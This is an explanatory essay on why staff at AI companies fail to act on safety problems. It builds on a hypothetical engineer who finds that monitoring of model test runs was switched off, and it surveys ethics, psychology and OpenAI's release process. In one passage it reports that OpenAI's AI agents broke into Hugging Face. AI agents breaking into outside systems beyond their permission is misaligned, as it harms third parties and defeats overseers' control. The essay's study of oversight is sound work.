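# Why staff who recognise AI safety problems often fail to act, and how organisational incentives shape that gap

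## What it means to see a safety problem and not act on it

The recognition-action gap is the difference between seeing that something is wrong at work and doing something about it. The ancient Greeks had a word, akrasia, for knowing what is right and failing to do it. Business ethics scholars study much the same thing as the moral judgment-action gap, which *Moral Development in Business Ethics* (DeTienne, Ellertson and colleagues, 2019) defines as the inconsistency of people who know what is right but do what they know is wrong. In companies that build AI, the person who first sees a fault in a model, or in how the company tests it, may be an engineer several levels below whoever decides to release the model.

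In a hypothetical case, an engineer maintains the testing software at a company that trains large AI models. A week before the launch of a new model that can browse the web and run its own code, she reviews the previous night's test runs and finds that about a third have no monitoring record. Someone had switched the monitor off to make the runs faster, so no person or program was watching what the model did in those runs between receiving a task and submitting an answer. The model's scores look fine. The launch meeting is on Thursday, but she isn't part of it, and another team is responsible for monitoring.

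The details are made up but the pressures are realistic. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at about 20 percent. But going without monitoring is risky. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company now monitors its most capable models in most settings because, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), sandboxing (walling a model off from outside systems) is not enough by itself.

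### Four points at which she can stop

The psychologist James Rest argued in 1983 that a person needs four qualities to act morally, and that without them there will be gaps between judgement and behaviour. DeTienne and colleagues list the four as sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. To act on a safety problem, an engineer has to notice it, judge what is right, intend to do it and carry it out.

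An engineer who sees a blank column in a log recognises a safety problem only if she also sees that it could mean harm to somebody and that she could do something about it. If she is tired, she might assume the missing records are a storage fault, file a ticket and go home. Strictly speaking, this is not a recognition-action gap, because she never recognised a safety problem.

A staff member who sees a danger still has to judge what should happen. She might decide that the launch can go ahead, reasoning that the sandbox held last time, the unmonitored runs were the easy ones, and the safety team probably knows. Some of that may be true. An outsider cannot easily tell whether her decision is a sound judgement or an excuse, and she may not be able to either.

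If she concludes that the company should repeat the tests, she still has reasons not to press for it. Her team has worked towards this launch for months, her performance review is in a few weeks, and she wants people to keep finding her easy to work with. She will form the intention to act only if repeating the tests matters more to her than these other concerns.

Then she has to carry it out. She drafts a message to the person running the launch, softens it twice before sending it, gets back "noted, thanks", and must decide whether to push. Nerve and persistence help here, as does practical knowledge, such as who is responsible for the monitor and who can get two days on a computing cluster at short notice.

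Rest's scheme is better for finding the step at which someone failed than for grading people. DeTienne and colleagues relay an objection from the philosopher Howard Curzer that people develop at different rates in different spheres of life, whereas Rest's approach assigns each person a single level. An engineer who speaks bluntly in code reviews can still stay silent in front of executives. DeTienne and colleagues also report that the ability to reason accurately about moral issues is a surprisingly weak predictor of behaviour, so an engineer who judges the case correctly may still stop at one of the later steps.

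Rest located all four qualities inside the person, which creates another difficulty when applying them to a workplace. An engineer who has plenty of character but no permission to repeat the tests will also fail to carry out her intention.

### What she could do

At least six courses are open to her:

- Fix it. She switches the monitor back on and repeats the runs, if she has the access and the computing time.
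- Raise it with her manager or with the team that owns the monitor.
- Escalate it, over their heads or through a formal reporting channel, if the answer is no or never comes.
- Refuse to sign off on the test results, or to do any more work on the launch.
- Leave the company, quietly or with a public explanation.
- Disclose it outside, to a regulator, say, or a journalist.

The risk to her mostly rises as she goes down this list. Retaliation, meaning a penalty for speaking up, can range from a lost promotion to dismissal or a lawsuit. Whistleblowing includes using formal internal channels as well as disclosing to outsiders, so she may become a whistleblower without contacting anyone outside the company.

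The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is going wrong: exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up to get the fault fixed). Loyalty is an attachment that can lead a person to speak up when she might otherwise have left. Raising and escalating a problem are forms of voice, as is disclosure, which has a different audience. Refusal is somewhere between exit and voice, since she withdraws from one piece of work but stays to argue about it. Quietly fixing the problem is neither, which is perhaps why people writing about dissent tend to overlook it.

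Exit and voice interfere with each other. Writing about American life, Hirschman asked why anyone would object and get into trouble when they could simply leave. An engineer with two other job offers might ask the same. Departures also affect the people who stay. In some of his cases, including Nigeria's railways and public schools, exit failed to improve anything, and losing the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members fatally weakened voice. If the three colleagues who cared most about monitoring resigned in the spring, our engineer has nobody to back her up in the autumn.

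Loyalty can delay people's objections and then make them more forceful. Hirschman argued that people who have sacrificed a lot to join something put off admitting any doubts about it, and some decide that the fault must lie in themselves. When they can no longer suppress the doubts, they may speak with unusual force, because they want the place to live up to what they believed about it. Hirschman was describing immigrants and their new country, so applying this to staff is an analogy. Still, an engineer who moved continents to join a company whose mission she believes in could well be slower than others to object, and harder to quieten once she has started.

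### Three situations that look the same from outside

If the launch goes ahead on schedule and nobody ever repeats the unmonitored runs, there could be at least three quite different explanations.

In the simplest case, an employee has a safety concern and doesn't voice it, which researchers call silence. Any remedy has to make her more likely to speak up. She may need practice at raising awkward subjects, a manager who does not punish bad news, or legal protection against retaliation. Making more computing time available would change little, because nobody knows she wants it.

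Sometimes an engineer raises a safety problem clearly and early, and the head of the launch hears her out but overrules her. A course in speaking up would not help her, since she has already done what it teaches. A check on the decision might help, such as a written reason, an appeal, or a review by someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. The decision may also have been right. For example, the head of the launch may have known that another team had run the same tasks with full monitoring.

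Sometimes nobody disputes a safety concern, but it still goes unaddressed. A staff member asks to repeat some runs, and her manager thanks her and agrees. But the cluster is full until after the launch, and neither of them has the recognised authority to delay, change or stop the work. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), from the University of Manchester, calls this "ethical awareness without ethical agency". She needs staff time or the right to move the launch date. An anonymous hotline would not help her, because she has already told everybody.

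Researchers who surveyed staff only on whether they had seen problems go unfixed would count all three cases alike. One case can also lead to another. An engineer whose managers overruled her in March may keep quiet in June, and an observer who arrives in June will see a timid employee and recommend courage, when it would be more useful to ask what happened the last time she spoke up.

### Who can delay a release

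How much an employee's objection can achieve depends on who has the power to stop a launch. OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail, though other companies' procedures may differ. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders whom top management appoints for one-year terms. If the model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or recommend stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They may also decide without the group, which cannot hold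 up the decision. The board can reverse that decision, and OpenAI has said that management will brief the board's safety committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results.

Under this procedure, the hypothetical engineer would have a place to report her missing records. The safeguards report is supposed to include any notable limitations in its own evidence, and a third of the test runs lacking monitoring would surely qualify. But nothing in the framework lets her delay the launch, and she can only inform the people who decide or those who advise them.

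In May OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin. By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so delays do happen, at least when the leadership wants them.

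Two other changes could give an engineer's objection more weight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If that became a firm rule for testing as well, someone would have to explain any gap in the monitoring records in writing before work continued. The company has also agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. That access, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lets them investigate and report but gives them no vote on whether to launch.

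### Four explanations, and where they part

There are four explanations for why the engineer's discovery might not lead to action. The personal explanation is that she lacks the moral commitment, skill or nerve to act on what she knows. The cultural explanation is that she has learned from the shared and mostly unwritten expectations of her workplace that people there do not delay launches. The incentives explanation is that the company rewards shipping, speaking up could do her serious harm, and someone else has the power to stop the launch. The fourth explanation is that holding back is often justified, because she has only part of the information, may be wrong, and works alongside people whose job is to weigh the risk.

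In practice, people mix these explanations together. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, ITPro reported, the state's attorney general alleged an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is a claim about incentives as much as about culture. We can tell the explanations apart by imagining that a braver colleague replaces the engineer and nothing else changes. If the failure lies in the person, the tests are repeated, but if it lies in authority, the colleague sends a more forceful email and the company still launches on the same day.

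The first question is whether AI staff mostly stay silent or mostly speak up and get overruled, because training people to speak up can only address silence. The second is whether that training changes what people do at work or only what they say in a classroom. Supporters of culture reform have to show that it lasts when pay and promotion still favour speed. Supporters of new rewards and legal protections have to show that people use them, and that they bring out more well-founded concerns than false alarms. Much of the research on speaking up comes from other kinds of workplace, so it is also unclear how much of it applies to a company racing to release its next model.

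## The view that the failure lies in the person

Suppose the engineer who found the missing monitoring records has a colleague with the same job title and manager, who opens the same log on the same morning. The colleague spends the day chasing whoever owns the monitor and refuses to let the matter drop. The engineer files a ticket and goes back to work. The company pays them in the same way and gives neither the power to delay the launch, so pay and authority cannot explain why only one of them acted, and the explanation must be something about the two people.

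People who hold this view can accept that a harsh manager silences most of a team, but they ask why some members still speak up. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites a survey at a military base in which 26 percent of those who had observed wrongdoing reported it, and another in the Australian public sector in which 39 percent did.

Real colleagues are harder to compare than these two engineers. One may need the job to keep her visa, or hold shares that she will lose if she leaves before March, so someone who looks timid may just have more to lose. The witnesses in the surveys are also hard to compare, because they had seen different kinds of wrongdoing. In a laboratory, researchers can put everyone in the same position, and some people still act while most do not. Philosophers were arguing about what separates the two groups long before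 psychologists began to measure it.

### Weakness of will

Socrates taught that to know the good is to do it. If he was right, an engineer who lets a launch go ahead never really knew that the company should repeat the tests, and the gap between recognising a problem and acting on it is an illusion. Aristotle thought that people could have knowledge without using it, as a drunk can recite verses without understanding them. The engineer could pass an exam on the dangers of unmonitored runs, yet fail to use that knowledge on the evening before the launch, when her team is in high spirits. Aristotle's remedy was practice. DeTienne and colleagues describe his virtues as qualities, such as courage, that people develop through practice and social influence until these qualities become an essential part of who they are.

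In 1970 the philosopher Donald Davidson put the puzzle more sharply by asking how anyone could freely and knowingly act against their own judgement, given that people seem to do whatever they judge best. He answered by separating two judgements. The engineer weighs everything she can think of and concludes that her reasons, taken together, favour pressing for a repeat. She can still judge outright that letting it go is better, and act on that. According to Davidson, she has not contradicted herself, but she is being irrational, because a rational person acts on what all her available reasons favour.

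The later philosopher Richard Holton defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too easily. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention someone forms to withstand a temptation she expects. Suppose the engineer resolves on Monday to raise the missing records at Wednesday's team meeting, knowing she will want to avoid it. By Wednesday she has persuaded herself that the meeting is the wrong place, and she says nothing. She is then doing what she thinks best, so Davidson's description doesn't fit her, but Holton would still call her weak-willed. If she had learned on Tuesday that another team had already repeated the runs with full monitoring, dropping the plan would have been sensible.

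Holton's account suggests more practical remedies than Davidson's for an employee who recognises a safety problem but doesn't act. If she simply fails to act on her own judgement, as Davidson's account implies, there seems to be little anyone can offer her except encouragement. On Holton's account, she can make her resolution harder to abandon, for example by telling a colleague about it on Monday, or by putting the item on Wednesday's agenda while she still intends to raise it.

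### Whether a sincere judgement must motivate

Some people agree that a launch is wrong but feel no motivation to act. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person can be sincere. Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it, at least in someone who is thinking rationally. They would suspect that an unmoved engineer is only repeating what the safety team says, or that exhaustion has stopped her judgement from motivating her. Externalists hold that motivation comes from a separate desire, such as caring about doing right, so they think she may sincerely believe the launch is wrong and still not care.

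Internalists and externalists can give the same account of the engineer who drafts a message, softens it twice and gives up after the reply "noted, thanks". She felt some motivation, but something else outweighed it. More silent staff probably resemble her than resemble someone who recognises a problem and shrugs, so the dispute may matter little for most of them. It matters more for what an employer can expect from teaching ethics. If internalists are right, teaching someone to sincerely judge that she should act gives her at least a weak motivation to do so. If externalists are right, she could come to that judgement and still have no motivation to act, unless she already cared.

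### Moral reasoning and moral identity

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work still features in the standard textbooks on business ethics, studied moral reasoning. From the 1950s he presented people with moral dilemmas and graded how they justified their answers. He described six stages. People at the first stage ask how to avoid punishment, and at the second how to get the most for themselves. At the third they ask how to gain the trust of their peers, and at the fourth how to uphold social order. At the fifth they ask about justice, and at the sixth about what is universally correct. Kohlberg thought that few people reach the last two stages. He also thought that people advance by thinking actively about moral issues and having others challenge their views, because direct instruction does not produce new ways of thinking.

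The stages rank people's reasons, so they are a poor guide to what anyone will do. An engineer at the lowest stage might report the missing records at once because she fears being blamed later. A colleague three stages higher might keep quiet because the release procedure gives the decision to others.

DeTienne and colleagues' more basic complaint is that Kohlberg's theory has no good explanation for a person who understands what is right and doesn't do it. Kohlberg traced immoral behaviour in anyone below the sixth stage to an inability to reason from universal principles. DeTienne and colleagues also cite research by Hannah and colleagues suggesting that someone who reasons at an advanced level in one role may behave badly in another.

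Another psychologist, Augusto Blasi, tried to explain the gap between moral judgement and action by how people see themselves. In his 1983 model, whether a person acts depends partly on how central moral values are to her identity. She must also judge that acting is her own responsibility, moving from "the company should repeat these tests" to "I should see that it does". A desire for self-consistency then makes it uncomfortable to hold that judgement and do nothing.

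The hypothetical engineer is most likely to stop at the judgement of responsibility. Because another team runs the monitoring, she can sincerely and correctly believe that something should be done without concluding that it is up to her. On Blasi's account, someone with a strong moral identity would generally feel responsible anyway.

DeTienne and colleagues cite critics who find Blasi's ideas abstract and thinly tested, with much of the evidence coming from self-reports. Other researchers have studied people already known for exemplary conduct. Colby and Damon found that such people experienced their own interests and their moral goals as the same thing. Hart and Fegley found that exemplary teenagers were more likely than others to describe themselves in moral terms, such as honest and helpful. But these researchers chose people who had already acted well, so years of good conduct may have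 shaped how those people saw themselves, rather than the reverse.

### Whose approval she wants

In *The Link Between Ethical Judgment and Action in Organizations*, Jones and Ryan proposed that people at work decide how to act by estimating how much moral approval, or approbation, an action will earn. This approval can come from themselves or from their referent group, the people whose opinions guide their behaviour.

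The engineer first estimates how responsible this group would hold her. She considers how severe the consequences could be, how certain it is that keeping quiet would be wrong, how complicit she is and how much pressure she is under. The missing records could matter a great deal, but she isn't sure they do. Somebody else switched off the monitor, and everyone knows how badly the company wants to launch on time. She decides the group would hold her only slightly responsible.

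Next she picks a plan, such as filing a ticket, and estimates how much approval it would earn her. If that is at least the minimum she can tolerate, she will probably form a firm intention and carry it out. If it isn't, she keeps thinking until she has a plan that meets the minimum.

A person who decides in this way can do too little and still feel fine about it, because she stops looking once she has a plan she considers good enough. What she does also depends heavily on whose opinion she has in mind. The launch team may think filing a ticket is conscientious, while her former colleagues in safety research may think it feeble. She has some choice about whose opinion to care about, but the company decides who she works with every day, so even this explanation, which focuses on the individual, depends a good deal on the workplace.

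Jones and Ryan also describe someone who works out her responsibility before she decides what to do. Other psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, think that people make moral judgements quickly and intuitively and produce the reasoning afterwards. In that case, the engineer may have decided within a minute of seeing the log to let the matter go, and everything she tells herself later is an attempt to justify that decision.

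### How people excuse themselves

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for one form of this failure, in which people switch off the guilt or shame that would normally stop them from doing something they believe is wrong. He described eight ways people do this, all of them easy to imagine in the week before a launch.

- **Moral justification.** She tells herself that the launch serves a greater good, since a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones.
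- **Euphemistic labelling.** Her team calls the unmonitored runs "fast mode".
- **Advantageous comparison.** A competitor released its last model with hardly any testing.
- **Displacement of responsibility.** The head of the launch makes the decision, and she only runs the software.
- **Diffusion of responsibility.** Forty people can open that log, so why should she be the one to speak?
- **Disregarding or distorting the consequences.** Nothing bad happened in the runs that anyone watched.
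- **Dehumanisation.** The people whom a faulty model might harm become "edge cases".
- **Attribution of blame.** Anyone who gives an AI agent access to a bank account has only himself to blame.

Several of these statements could be true. Sometimes the head of the launch does have the authority and better information, and the engineer is describing her job accurately. Her statement alone is therefore not enough to diagnose moral disengagement. The evidence would be stronger if she accepted the excuse only when acting was inconvenient, or looked for it after she had decided not to act.

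A person's circumstances may also lead her to make excuses. Fischer and colleagues describe an employee who accepts responsibility for correcting a wrong but cannot think of a way to do it. To relieve the discomfort, she then denies that it was ever her responsibility. An engineer with no way to raise a concern at the launch meeting might do the same, and her colleagues would see only that she didn't seem to care.

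Someone who excuses herself still sees an ethical question. In ethical fading, a term from the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, people stop noticing the ethical side of a decision and see only a question about schedules or costs. The engineer asks whether repeating the runs is worth two days of computing time, decides it isn't, and feels no guilt because she didn't see the question as a moral one. She has no gap between recognition and action because she no longer recognises the problem. Some psychologists go further and deny any gap between moral judgement and action. As DeTienne and colleagues explain, these researchers think that people sort decisions into moral, conventional and personal ones, and act on whichever kind takes precedence.

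Chugh and Kern argue in *Ethical Learning* that such lapses are ordinary. They use the term "bounded ethicality" to describe how people care about being ethical and believe that they are, while automatic mental processes hide from them how often they fall short. They also distinguish being ethical from feeling ethical. A consultant whose client has overpaid can be and feel ethical by pointing out the mistake. If he keeps the money, reasoning that he did plenty of work he never billed for, he only feels ethical. The engineer's ticket might similarly let her feel that she has dealt with the matter.

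A lapse threatens the self-image of someone who badly wants to be good, and Chugh and Kern propose that such a person will work harder to explain it away. This is a problem for Blasi's supporters, because a strong moral identity could then lead some people to act and make others better at not noticing that they haven't. Researchers would need to measure both effects to find out which is larger.

### How well these qualities predict conduct

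*Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?* (Hertz and Krettenauer, 2016) combined 111 studies of the link between moral identity and moral behaviour. The average correlation was 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an office where half the staff have a strong moral identity and half of all staff speak up, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that 61 percent of those with a strong moral identity spoke up, against 39 percent of the rest. That difference would matter to an employer, but guessing who would speak up from moral identity alone would be wrong for about two people in five.

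The correlation was 0.25 when people described both their identity and their behaviour, but 0.17 when researchers observed the behaviour directly. Moral identity also predicted behaviour no better than other psychological measures, such as moral judgement and moral emotions, so Blasi's hope that it would bridge the gap has not worked out. The relationship is positive on average, though Chugh and Kern may be right that a strong moral identity can backfire for some people.

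Little of that evidence concerns whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combines 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing all correlated more strongly with whether people said they would blow the whistle than with whether they did. Researchers who use hypothetical cases will therefore tend to overestimate the influence of whatever they study, including personal qualities.

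Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, compared intention and action in a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. He asked those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company whether they had reported it, and asked the others to imagine such a case and rate how likely they would be to report it. On a scale from 1 to 5, people imagining a case averaged 3.35. Those who had faced a real one averaged 2.70, with yes scored as 5 and no as 1, which means a little over 40 percent had reported it. Older employees were more likely to say they would report, but age, gender, seniority and length of service made no detectable difference to whether people had reported a real case.

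Fear of retaliation went with less reporting in both groups, with a coefficient of -0.32 for people with real cases and -0.08 for people imagining one. Part of that fourfold difference comes from the scale. People with real cases could score only 1 or 5, whereas people imagining a case could also choose points in between, and more spread-out answers tend to produce larger coefficients. When Oelrich treated the answers as yes or no and, among people imagining a case, kept only those who had chosen 1 or 5, the coefficients were -0.40 and -0.35, too close to tell apart. His other tests did show a difference, so people probably do underestimate how much fear will affect them, though perhaps by less than a factor of four. The two groups were also different people, so the survey can't show that anyone failed to do what they said they would.

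*To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) reports an experiment that observed behaviour directly at a university in Amsterdam. A stern experimenter asked each of 149 students to name some fellow students. He then described a sensory deprivation study in Rome in which the participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had begged to stop, but the researchers had carried on. He said he wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic statement urging the people they had named to take part, without mentioning the harm. Then he left the room. The student had a mailbox and forms at hand for reporting the study anonymously to a research committee.

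The researchers also described the set-up in detail to a separate group of 138 students and asked them what they would do and what the average student would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the statement | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

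People badly misjudged how others would act, and misjudged their own behaviour even more. Of the 14 students who reported the study, nine had first written the statement the experimenter asked for, so an observer in the room could easily have thought they were simply obeying.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people who know something is wrong, because some of the 114 who complied without reporting may have seen nothing wrong with the request or trusted the committee to stop the study. They also had only ten minutes to think, in an unfamiliar room, whereas an engineer has days to decide and colleagues to consult but could lose her job for speaking up.

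### The situationist objection

Every student in that Amsterdam laboratory faced the same request, and a minority refused or reported it. If personal qualities explain who acts, the minority should have differed from the rest. The researchers measured six broad personality traits, including honesty, and how much each student cared about other people's outcomes, but found no significant differences among those who obeyed, refused or reported.

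The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris had already built an argument on earlier experiments with similar results. In the best-known experiment, by Stanley Milgram, 65 percent of participants obeyed an instruction to give a man what seemed to be lethal electric shocks. Situationists such as Harman and Doris conclude that what people do depends much more on the details of their situation than on traits such as courage or honesty. Harman doubted that character traits in the ordinary sense exist. Doris accepted narrow traits, such as bravery in code reviews, but did not think they could be used to predict much about how someone behaves elsewhere.

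A different experiment from the same line of research fits their case. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task. Only 30 percent followed the orders, and most refused at some point. Seeing the victim may have made refusal easier than it was for the students in Amsterdam, whose victims were still hypothetical, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

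Defenders of character reply that virtue was always expected to be rare. Aristotle thought it took long practice and good judgement, and he would not have expected most students to have it. They also argue that a single act in a strange laboratory is a poor test of a trait. Both replies are reasonable, but the first implies that a company cannot build its safety process around virtue, because hardly anybody has it.

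The Amsterdam experiment may also have had too few whistleblowers, only 14, and could easily have missed a real difference. Fischer and colleagues calculated the correlations behind its null result and found some of medium size. More emotional people, meaning those who were more fearful and sentimental, were less likely to report the study (-0.25), and people more open to experience were more likely to (0.23). Honesty had almost no correlation with reporting the study (0.02), but it had a correlation of 0.30 with whistleblowing in an economic game. Fischer and colleagues attribute the inconsistent findings mainly to undeveloped theory, along with small samples and different methods. They think each stage of the decision brings out different traits, so researchers should predict which trait will matter at each stage.

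*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) supports this view for one trait. Across six versions of an experiment, with 600 students in total, those low in right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, a readiness to submit to established authority and punish those who defy it) disobeyed more. Circumstances also affected disobedience.

The situationists' stronger claim, that character makes no difference, looks wrong, but their weaker claim is still a serious problem for this view of the gap. Traits can help explain which students were among the 9 percent who reported, but not why the figure was 9 percent rather than 60, since all the students had the same experimenter, the same instructions and the same few minutes. Similarly, a company can learn why one engineer spoke up by looking at her, but comparing staff with one another will not help much to explain why almost nobody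 does.

### Reforms aimed at the person

The most direct reform is to hire different people. DeTienne and colleagues suggest that managers may want candidates who describe themselves in moral terms, and call for research on whether employers can measure integrity when hiring. But a candidate can easily learn to use such terms. Asking what she would do if she found a safety problem would be nearly useless, judging by the Amsterdam students, 96 percent of whom predicted that they would refuse or report. It seems more promising to ask what she did the last time she disagreed with a manager, and to check with someone who was there.

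Ethics training can aim at different faults. A follower of Kohlberg would have staff argue through hard cases to improve their reasoning. Chugh and Kern want people to accept that they will have lapses and to learn from the small ones. Their "ethical learner" cares about being ethical, knows that her behaviour falls short of her self-image and believes that effort can improve it. An engineer with those habits might look back at her ticket after the launch and ask whether it was enough. Chugh and Kern add that she needs psychological safety, a team's shared belief that no one will be punished or humiliated for speaking up, so even a reform aimed at the individual relies on the people around her. None of this shows whether such training changes behaviour at work.

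Rehearsal follows more naturally from Holton's idea of a resolution. Staff practise whom to call, how to open the conversation and what to say if the reply is only "noted, thanks". An engineer who has decided in advance what she will say has less chance to talk herself out of it. But practice does not make retaliation any less likely. In Oelrich's survey, people whose companies had more compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct and training, were more likely to report wrongdoing but no less afraid of what would happen to them if they did.

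## The view that the failure lies in workplace culture

Supporters of the cultural explanation think that most people take their cue from their colleagues, so a whole group can stay quiet about a danger that most of its members privately see. New staff learn a company's written rules in their first week, and they learn the unwritten ones by watching how people behave, including what happens to anyone who asks an awkward question just before a launch.

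If this view is right, culture could explain why nearly everyone at the company keeps quiet, which personality could not. Replacing the engineer with someone braver might achieve little, because after a few months the new person would have learned from colleagues to keep quiet too.

### Unspoken rules about speaking up

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described organisational silence, in which employees throughout an organisation hold back what they know about its problems. They traced it to managers, many of whom fear negative feedback and some of whom tacitly believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions at the top, provide few ways to report bad news and react badly when they hear it. Their staff discuss these experiences with one another and conclude that speaking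 up is pointless or dangerous, a belief that newcomers can pick up from colleagues without testing it.

A single remark may be enough for staff to start to think that objections are unwelcome. When OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, chief executive Sam Altman told them "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He was talking about military operations, and these employees had not kept quiet. But an engineer who heard about the remark second-hand might decide that objections to a launch were unwelcome too.

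Morrison and Milliken's paper was theoretical. When they and Patricia Hewlin later interviewed 40 employees, 34 could recall at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. Forty interviews cannot show how common silence is in general, but they suggest that employees can stay silent even when their employer is not unusually harsh.

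James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied the rules that employees carry in their heads about when it is safe to speak. They drew on interviews with 190 people at a large technology company and on later surveys, and in 2011 described five of these rules, which they called implicit voice theories:

- The boss probably feels attached to the present way of working and will take criticism of it personally.
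- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of other people.
- Speaking up will harm your career.

The engineer with the missing monitoring records could easily break all five. She doesn't know who switched off the monitor, and it may have been her manager's idea. She has no data showing that anything went wrong, because that data would be in the missing records. The people who could delay the launch are her manager's superiors, and the obvious place to tell them is a meeting her manager attends.

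Most of these rules are reasonable manners, but people follow them without checking whether their current boss would mind, often because of something that happened under a previous one. A manager who wants to hear bad news may therefore not hear any for a long time. In the surveys, these beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other influences. The answers were self-reported, though, and someone who kept quiet out of laziness might prefer to attribute it to tact.

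### Seven worried people out of ten

Suppose ten people attend the launch meeting, and seven of them are privately worried about the unmonitored runs. The head of the launch asks whether anyone has concerns. Each worried person sees nine calm faces and concludes that she is the only one worried. Nobody speaks, and all ten leave more confident that the team is happy to go ahead.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a term that goes back to Floyd Allport and Daniel Katz in 1931. Each of the seven worried employees hides her worry but assumes that the others who look calm really are, so she thinks she is the only one of the ten who is worried.

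A slight change in one person's willingness to speak can determine whether a whole team speaks up or stays silent. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how people with different thresholds for joining in can prompt one another to act. Suppose seven people on a team are worried. One will speak unprompted, another will speak once one colleague has, another needs to hear two, and so on up to the last, who needs to hear six. All seven end up speaking. But if the boldest is slightly more cautious and waits for somebody else to start, nobody speaks. An observer would think the first team more courageous than the second, although six of the seven worried people are the same in both.

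James Westphal and Michael Bednar found something similar in real boardrooms. In 2005 they reported on surveys of outside directors (those who do not work for the company) at 228 American firms. Directors tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their concerns about the firm's strategy, and this made them less likely to voice those concerns when the firm was doing badly. Most had a career elsewhere, so fear of losing a livelihood explains their silence less convincingly than it would explain an engineer's.

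### The bystander effect

Even when people know that their colleagues have seen the same problem, each may leave it to somebody else. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané asked students in New York to talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One speaker, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out. The figure was 62 percent among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who believed four others were. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, one of the excuses on Bandura's list.

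These percentages describe one listener's chance of acting, but the victim would care more about whether anybody came. If five listeners each had a 31 percent chance of going for help, and acted independently, the chance that at least one would go is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent, which is practically the same as with a single listener.

Those students could not see one another. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke came through a vent into a room where students were filling in forms. Of those sitting alone, 75 percent reported it. At that rate, if students in groups of three had acted independently, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98 percent of groups, but this happened in only three of the eight groups. Each student could see that the others were not alarmed, as in the launch meeting. Eight groups is a very small sample, but the difference is large, and it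 suggests that seeing colleagues stay calm is a stronger deterrent to reporting than only knowing they are there.

Later research made the bystander effect look smaller and more conditional. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined experiments with more than 7,700 participants and found that, on average, people were less likely to help when others were present. The difference was smaller in dangerous emergencies, where the need was easier to recognise and other bystanders could offer physical support. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues reported on security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of them, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

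A street fight is obvious to everyone who sees it, but a blank column in a log is ambiguous, like the smoke. It could be a storage fault, and forty people may have scrolled past it without comment. The footage is therefore reassuring about public emergencies, but less so about faults that people must interpret before they can recognise them.

### How a fault becomes normal

In the examples so far, somebody is worried and keeps quiet, but a group can also get so used to a fault that its members stop worrying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

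Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the gas in. Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They had not expected this from the design, but they studied the damage, worked out that the seal still had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable, and the next flight returned safely.

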